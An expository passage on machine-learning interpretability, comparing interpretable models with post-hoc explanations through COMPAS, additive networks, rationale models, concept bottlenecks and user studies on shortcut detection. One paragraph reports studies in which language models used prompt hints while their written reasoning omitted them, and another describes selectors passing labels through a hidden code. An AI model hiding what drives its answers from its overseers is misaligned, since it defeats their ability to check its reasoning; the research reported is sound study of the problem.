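Her alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules, which the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

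The argument about matching is sound for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. It doesn't cover narrower statements, such as "deleting 'not' raises the score by 4", which can be exactly true of a network nobody can interpret. The COMPAS comparison is also weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand and, judging from its documentation, it would probably be interpretable if the company published it.

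### What do interpretable models cost?

Rudin proposes that no black box be deployed for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal to require deployers to prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Proving that something doesn't exist is very hard, so this version would come close to a ban. Rudin's weaker alternative, which would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, seems easier to enforce.

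Both proposals depend on how much accuracy interpretable models lose. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. She also argues from theory that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that a large set probably includes a simple model. She accepts that, as a result, a small change to the data may lead an algorithm to a completely different model. A rejected applicant would then get an exact account of the model in use, but the reasons would have been different under another, equally accurate model.

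Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, had taken the opposite view two years earlier, calling the restriction to interpretable models "often a severe limitation". Later evidence on tabular data is closer to Rudin's position. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by only a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces an interpretable network for tabular data that, in its own tests, matched opaque models on some datasets and performed slightly worse than XGBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, on several others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that models built to be especially sparse took significantly longer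 to train.

Images and language are harder, because a single pixel or word means little without its surroundings. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. Madsen and colleagues object that most companies that use language models lack the staff to design their own, so they choose between simple models that aren't competitive and opaque pretrained networks. In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025) call for neural networks that are interpretable by design, and reject both explaining black boxes and returning to traditional simple models.

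A model from an interpretable family can also be too big to read. Rudin cites the estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once, and criticises older algorithms for producing trees with 200 conditions where five would do. She notes that a large set of rules can still give a short explanation for each case. That would help an applicant, but not an auditor who needs to know how the model treats everyone.

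### Additive networks and the missing product

A neural additive model gives each input feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Each fᵢ can be any curve, and a user can plot it. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress in *Neural Additive Models* that the plots are "an *exact* description" of how the model computes a prediction. To explain one applicant's score, we read one value off each curve. The explanation is faithful to the entire calculation from the features to the score, while most other designs guarantee less. This exactness doesn't make the features themselves understandable, so the curve for an obscure feature is uninformative.

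The table compares the accuracy of this design with that of simpler and more complex models. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes. Higher AUC and lower prediction errors are better.

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
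| Unrestricted network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

Additivity has almost no effect on performance in the first two tasks, but raises the error on house prices by 14% compared with an unrestricted network. The house-price inputs include longitude and latitude, which only specify a location together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that additive models lose performance on data dominated by complex interactions, but are competitive on tabular data in general.

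Negation is also an interaction, so an additive model can't reproduce the toy classifier's scores. The empty text scores 0, so the constant is 0. "Not" alone scores 0, so "not" adds 0, and "good" alone scores 2, so "good" adds 2. The model must then give "not good" a score of 2, but the correct score is −2. Changing the curves doesn't help, because each word is either present or absent and the three shorter texts have already fixed every value. Adding a term for the pair that equals −4 when both words are present gives 2g − 4ng, which is correct for all eight texts.

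The explanation of "not good film" is then +2 for "good" and −4 for the combination. But even in this exact model, there is more than one way to divide the score among the terms. Agarwal and colleagues shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data. If we do the same here, with all eight texts equally common and the pair term also averaging zero for each of its words, we get the Fourier form from the section on SHAP, which gives −1 for "not", 0 for "good" and −1 for the pair. Both lists are complete and add up to −2. A reader who has the whole formula loses nothing, but one who sees only the single-word terms would see +2 for "good" in the first version and −1 for "not" in the second.

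Pair terms also make the model longer. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so a full description could need 465 plots, one for each feature and each pair. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, found a more fundamental difficulty. They looked for the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction while the others vary within a fixed range. For "not good film", that set is "not" and "good". In a purely additive network, an algorithm can find the set with a number of checks that grows only linearly. They prove that once terms can combine even a small, fixed number of features, the problem becomes as hard as it is for ordinary networks and can require exponentially many checks. So even if we can read every term of a model, we may be unable to work out which features are enough to guarantee its prediction.

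The proposed fix is to limit which features can interact, so that they fall into small separate groups. The algorithm can then find the smallest set of features exactly. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the sets contained 21.1% of the features on average, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for two methods that remove one feature at a time. Finding a set took about 12 minutes on average. On a bike-rental dataset, allowing terms with up to four features instead of two raised accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930, but made the exact search much harder to finish.

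### Classifiers that select their evidence first

The rationale models that found the decisive articles in beer reviews use two networks. The selector marks some words, and the predictor sees only those. This design guarantees that no other word can reach the predictor directly, but it doesn't show how the selector chose the words, and the selector is usually as opaque as any other network.

Suppose the selector passes on "good" whenever the complete text is positive and "film" whenever it is negative. The predictor learns that "film" means a negative review. For "not good film", the explanation is "film", which is faithful in the usual sense because the predictor received nothing else. But the selector had already determined the sentiment from "not" and "good", and it encoded the result by selecting "film".

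Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that training can reward such codes. Many methods train the two networks jointly to maximise

E[log q(y | selected features) − λ · (number of selected features)]

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the right label y, and λ is the penalty for each selected feature. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only ten possible labels, so the selector can reserve one pixel for each digit.

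The L2X method did almost exactly this. Restricted to one pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of digits correctly, although no single pixel contains enough information to recognise a digit. Jethani and colleagues then replaced its predictor with EVAL-X, a network trained on random selections of pixels, so it could not learn the selector's code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

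| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

ROAR would miss this problem, because its retrained network can learn the code from the positions of the selected pixels.

The selector can also leave out a feature that acts as a switch. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one feature determined which group of other features set the label. A selector can read the switch and pass on only the relevant group, and the predictor can then infer the switch's sign from the group it receives. L2X included the switch in 24% to 62% of its selections and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although the label always depended on it. In the toy classifier, "not" is a similar switch because it determines whether "good" counts for or against the film.

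REAL-X, the repair that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor only on random selections and then trains the selector to work with it. Its selections included the switch every time. On digits, REAL-X was four percentage points less accurate than a network that used all the pixels, which reached 97.8%. Two radiologists ranked its selections on chest X-rays well above those of three rivals, but they judged whether the marked regions were enough for a diagnosis, which is a test of plausibility. The repair prevents a private code but not every misleading selection. Like the networks trained to accept missing words, the predictor can still learn to use "film" as a stand-in for "not" if the two always occur together.

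*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) tests the same concern on text. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a rationale model's decision from the pattern of selected positions, without seeing any words. For one jointly trained model, the classifier guessed right for 69.1% of IMDb reviews, where chance is 50%, and for 41.4% of news articles, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, the rates were lower but still above chance, at 54.2% and 35.4%. Jacovi and Goldberg say this shows only that nothing prevented the predictor from using the pattern, and doesn't prove that it did.

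A selector can mislead without a hidden code, by passing on an acceptable word in place of the real reason. In their example, a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" goes with negative reviews. People avoid giving that as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate human highlights passes on "disappointed". The predictor does rely on "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. A model that was supposed to be interpretable has therefore produced the kind of harmless substitute reason that the US rule on credit notices is meant to prevent.

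Rationale models also tend to be less accurate than networks that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results in which FRESH made 14.7% more errors on IMDb, 50% more on news articles and 90% more on single sentences from film reviews. (An increase of 50% would turn an error rate of 10% into 15%.) They therefore suggest having the network classify the full text before any words are selected. A selector then looks for words that support the decision, and a final check confirms that the network makes the same decision from those words alone. Accuracy can't fall, because the decision comes first. For "not good film", the check rejects "film" and every other selection that lacks "not" or "good". But the method now guarantees only that the selected words are sufficient for the decision, so the explanation for a review with two damning words may show just one. The result is close to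 a post-hoc explanation of a network trained to handle missing words.

### Prototypes and concepts

Rudin's answer for images is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. One such network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it was trained on. The score of class c is

S_c = Σₖ w_ck · sₖ

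where sₖ is the picture's similarity to prototype k and w_ck is a learned weight. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

The weighted sum is faithful by construction, but it does not explain why the model scores two image parts as similar. An ordinary convolutional network turns both parts into lists of numbers, and the model compares only the lists. Two throats may count as similar because of their colour, their texture or the blurred background behind them, and the display shows the same two patches whichever it was. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, showed that traces of JPEG compression, which a viewer hardly notices, can lead such a network to matches that make no sense to people. "This part looks like that part" is therefore true by the network's measure of similarity, but a person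 may not find the parts alike. Madsen and colleagues criticise intrinsic explanations in general for often constraining only one part of a network and leaving the rest opaque.

A concept bottleneck model replaces the prototypes with named properties. One network predicts a score for each concept, such as "has a striped wing", and a final layer predicts the label from those scores alone. The developer needs training examples labelled with the concepts. A user can correct a wrong concept and rerun the final layer to see whether the prediction changes. The design guarantees that all information used to predict the label passes through the concept scores, but not that each score contains only what its name suggests.

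A score between 0 and 1 has room for extra information. Suppose the toy classifier has a single concept, "contains a negation", and its score also depends on "good":

| Text | Concept score | Rounded | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.0 | no | 0 |
| good | 0.1 | no | 2 |
| not good | 0.9 | yes | −2 |
| not | 1.0 | yes | 0 |

The concept is right in every row, yet a final layer that is itself a small network can recover the correct output from the decimals. The user sees "negation: yes" but can't tell that the model also used "good". Researchers call this leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found that learned concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, and that natural countermeasures don't fully remove it.

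Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the decimals, but here it also removes information the model needs. The model can then do no better than predict the average for each answer, −1 with a negation and 1 without, which is the same crude formula LIME gave with equal weights. Adding a second concept, "contains praise", restores the missing information, provided that the final layer can combine the two. So a leak can be a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a related problem in neural module networks, which assemble a calculation from parts with names like "filter" and "find-max-num". The assembly is readable, but each part is an opaque network with little guarantee that it does what its name describes.

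### B-cos networks

Böhle and colleagues introduced B-cos networks in 2022 to get an exact list of pixel contributions from a deep image classifier. They replace each ordinary unit with one that computes

(w · x) · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where x is the unit's input, w is a weight vector of length 1 and cos(x, w) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. When B is greater than 1, the unit responds weakly unless its input resembles its weights, which pushes training towards weights that match patterns in the data. Without added constants, the whole network reduces for any given image to

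S = Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) · xᵢ

so each input has a contribution and the contributions add up exactly to the score. The network also receives an inverted copy of each colour, which lets black pixels contribute. Böhle and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of standard designs.

However, the weights Wᵢ(x) depend on the image. Take one unit with B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and both inputs equal to 1. Its output is 1.39, of which the inputs contribute 0.59 and 0.79. If we set the second input to 0, the output falls to 0.36, a drop of 1.03 instead of 0.79, because the remaining input matches the weights less well. So the contributions describe this one calculation exactly, but they don't predict how the output would change if we deleted an input.

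An exact sum isn't unique to this design either, since gradient times input also adds up to the score in a ReLU network without bias terms. B-cos networks mainly produce contribution maps that look more like the objects in the picture. This makes the maps easier to read and more plausible, but doesn't by itself make them more faithful.

### Written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can still use the question in ways the reasoning doesn't mention. The written reasoning can seem to be an intrinsic explanation because it is part of the input to the final answer, but the original question is part of that input too. Planting evidence in the prompt can test for this too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A)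 more often on new questions, and their written reasoning defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. In a 2025 experiment by the AI developer Anthropic, prompts contained hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that models' explanations do help an observer predict their answers to related questions. Both findings can be true because an explanation can be informative about most of a model's behaviour and still leave out the hint that decided a particular answer.

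## Do these explanations help people catch a model that is right for the wrong reasons?

A classifier can score well on test data by relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with the task. An explanation exposes a shortcut only if it shows the feature and the reader realises that the model shouldn't be using it. Planted-evidence scores test only the first condition. User studies test both together, so a faithful explanation can still fail in them.

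### Snow, headers and a source tag

In the best-known success, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a study of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

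| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation, because both mistakes pointed to it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without LIME, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have helped. The change is large enough that LIME probably did help, but the test was easy because snow is simple to recognise in a highlighted patch and the students already knew about spurious correlations.

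Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without machine-learning expertise. One classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy, but was 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. It relied partly on words from the posts' headers. "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, was more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), but anyone choosing by test accuracy would have rejected it because it was less accurate on the posts (88.6%).

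Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two classifiers were good at picking the better one. They did best with LIME, but explanations from a simple word-removal method also worked well. In another experiment, workers read LIME explanations of the worse classifier and crossed out words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds of crossing out and retraining, the classifier was more accurate on the web pages. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round.

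Researchers have also found shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine an older type of image classifier that was not a neural network. When it recognised horses, the heatmaps often highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of many horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse, which confirmed that it was using the tag.

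*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from hospital records. Inspecting the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. As with the snow and the source tag, anyone who sees this feature listed immediately understands what is wrong.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who receives a finished network and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a shortcut (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) added to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes changed more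 than 85% of the predictions to the class with the shortcut, and as normal if it changed no more than 10%.

They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut. The table gives the visual similarity between plain gradient maps and this ideal map, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Network and image | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, image with tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
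| Ignores the tag, image with tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relies on the blur, image with blur | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. They also marked the tag when the network ignored it, and on the dog photographs they marked it slightly more for that network than for the one that relied on it. This is probably because a tag has sharp edges, which gradient maps tend to highlight even in untrained networks. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound network was relying on it.

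Adebayo and colleagues also asked whether maps of ordinary images, without the shortcut, would reveal a problem. They compared maps from the tag-reliant network with maps from the normal one, and the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for all methods except guided backpropagation, which scored at least 0.64. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. Two separately trained networks would probably give different maps anyway, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that a user would notice a problem, and a user usually has no normal network for comparison.

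Their user study is more direct evidence. They asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

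| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, shortcut network | Warning, normal network | Warning, shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the shortcut network. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using the network. With a warning, participants rejected the shortcut network only if they had TCAV. Those with SmoothGrad gave the normal network a 4 and the shortcut network a 3, the same as without a warning. TCAV is also of limited use against unknown shortcuts, because users must already suspect stripes to collect pictures of stripes and test for them.

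*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view. It proposes a measure for comparing types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective" at detecting such shortcuts. The measure can show that explanations contain a sign of the shortcut, but not whether a person would notice it. Participants in the dog-breed study mostly did not act on such signs.

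Saliency maps are more useful for checking a particular suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them for images that contain the suspected feature and for the class associated with it. Because the maps can raise false alarms, the user should also add or remove the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Automatic searches for suspicious features have trouble too. ACE, one such method, cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated a tag in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

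### Can people predict when a model will be wrong?

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether explanations help people predict a network's successes and failures. They use "attention" to mean heatmaps, and did not study attention weights. The heatmaps came from CAM (a predecessor of Grad-CAM), Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad.

They recruited 180 people with no background in computer vision and randomly divided them into nine groups. One group saw only images of birds and the predictions of a VGG-16 network. The other eight also saw explanations, with a different method for each group. All the participants then predicted whether the network would be right about further images. Akula and Zhu scored these predictions in two parts:

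- **Justified positive trust:** the share of the network's correct answers that the participant expected to be correct.
- **Justified negative trust:** the share of its wrong answers that the participant expected to be wrong.

Someone who always trusts the network scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The combined measure, "Reliance", is proportional to their sum, so someone who always distrusts the network gets the same Reliance score.

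None of the five heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Groups that saw TCAV scores or counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the image would have changed the answer, did significantly better than the heatmap groups. The heatmaps also didn't help participants judge which of three networks was the most reliable. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of TCAV at 7.4.

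The study averaged only 20 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Akula and Zhu describe the differences in trust without giving the scores. They chose image classification because earlier studies suggested that heatmaps are faithful for that task, but they did not check whether the heatmaps were faithful to their own network. We therefore can't tell whether participants misunderstood accurate maps or saw inaccurate ones.

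A study in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* also favours counterfactual explanations. It randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

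### Clinicians with a biased model

The largest of these studies tested whether explanations protect patients from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

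Each clinician first assessed two cases alone and later assessed six with model predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
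|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which was not statistically significant. The explanations may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but they probably did not make up for the whole loss of 11.3 points.

The explanations were heatmaps over the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs, where low bone density is a sign of old age. In this respect the heatmap appears to have been faithful, and it clearly showed that the model was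 using the wrong part of the image. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction, but not what the model detected there. To catch this model, a clinician had to notice that bones were highlighted, conclude that they were irrelevant to pneumonia, and then discount a confident prediction. A written explanation such as "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would have made the first two steps unnecessary.

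Smaller clinical studies also found little or uncertain benefit from adding an explanation to a prediction. The systematic review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time by themselves, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Because the model was helpful overall, the study provides little evidence about whether the maps would help people spot a bad one.

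*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found tentative evidence that explanations can help. Clinicians used the tool to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When its prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. A useful explanation should have both effects, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions sometimes misled clinicians into changing a correct diagnosis.

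Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers for *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* and found that only 44% proposed any validation centred on human users.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' marks

Another test, which needs no users, checks whether a heatmap covers the area an expert would mark. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate method, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

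These results matter to a doctor who wants to use a heatmap to find a diseased area, but they don't show that the maps were unfaithful. For the biased age model, a map that correctly highlighted the bones the model used would score worse on this test than one that hid the problem by highlighting the lungs. Overlap with an expert's marks therefore measures plausibility, or at best the accuracy of the network and the map together.

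### Training a network to have better explanations

Developers can also use the expert's marks during training. In explanation-guided learning, they add a second term to the usual training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · explanation loss

The explanation loss is large when the network's saliency map disagrees with the marks, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The hope is that a network whose map matches the marks will also use the right evidence.

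However, a network can satisfy the second term without changing its decisions. Suppose a classifier of film reviews relies entirely on the word "film". Let m be 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The positive score is 4m − 2 and the negative score is 0, so the classifier calls a review positive exactly when "film" occurs. In those reviews, the slope of the positive score is 4, so a gradient map of the predicted class reveals the shortcut. Now add −2m² to both scores. As in Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, this leaves every prediction and its confidence unchanged. But the slope of the positive score becomes 4 − 4m, which is 0 when "film" is present, and the slope of the negative score becomes −4m, which is 0 when it is absent. The map therefore gives "film" a value of 0 in every review.

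Whether real training produces anything similar is an empirical question. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied it with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background or a colour cast over the whole picture, each of which agreed with the label in 50, 80 or 95% of cases. They then trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with four kinds of guidance:

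| Guidance | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains the network on the clothing alone, with the background removed |
| Uncertainty | Discourages confident answers when the clothing is missing |
| Invariance | Penalises attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | Pushes the map to match the outline of the clothing |

Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether the network had stopped relying on a shortcut by measuring its accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Sufficiency and Uncertainty, which change the pictures the network learns from, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, with the clearest gains from Sufficiency. Invariance and Alignment, which act on the map, raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points but increased the share of the attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. The accuracy gains are probably slightly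 too high, because the researchers chose the λ that did best on the same measure.

A second test gave the network either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone. Sufficiency most reliably shifted the network towards using the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing and so remains when the background is removed. Invariance and Alignment had smaller, less consistent effects.

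The improvement in the maps also depended on the explanation method. The researchers had used plain gradients as the explanation during training, and the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients improved most. Maps from LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hide parts of the picture, improved less, and did so less consistently. If the network had really shifted to relying on the clothing, we would expect these methods to show it too. An auditor should therefore prefer an explanation method that the developer did not use in training.

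Better behaviour didn't guarantee more faithful maps either. With the most strongly correlated backgrounds, Sufficiency made the ResNet more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, yet all six explanation methods did worse on a removal test of faithfulness. In one case with the coloured square, combining all four kinds of guidance improved accuracy, increased reliance on the clothing and made the maps look better, but again lowered the faithfulness scores. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had. The maps from before the training looked worse but correctly highlighted the square.
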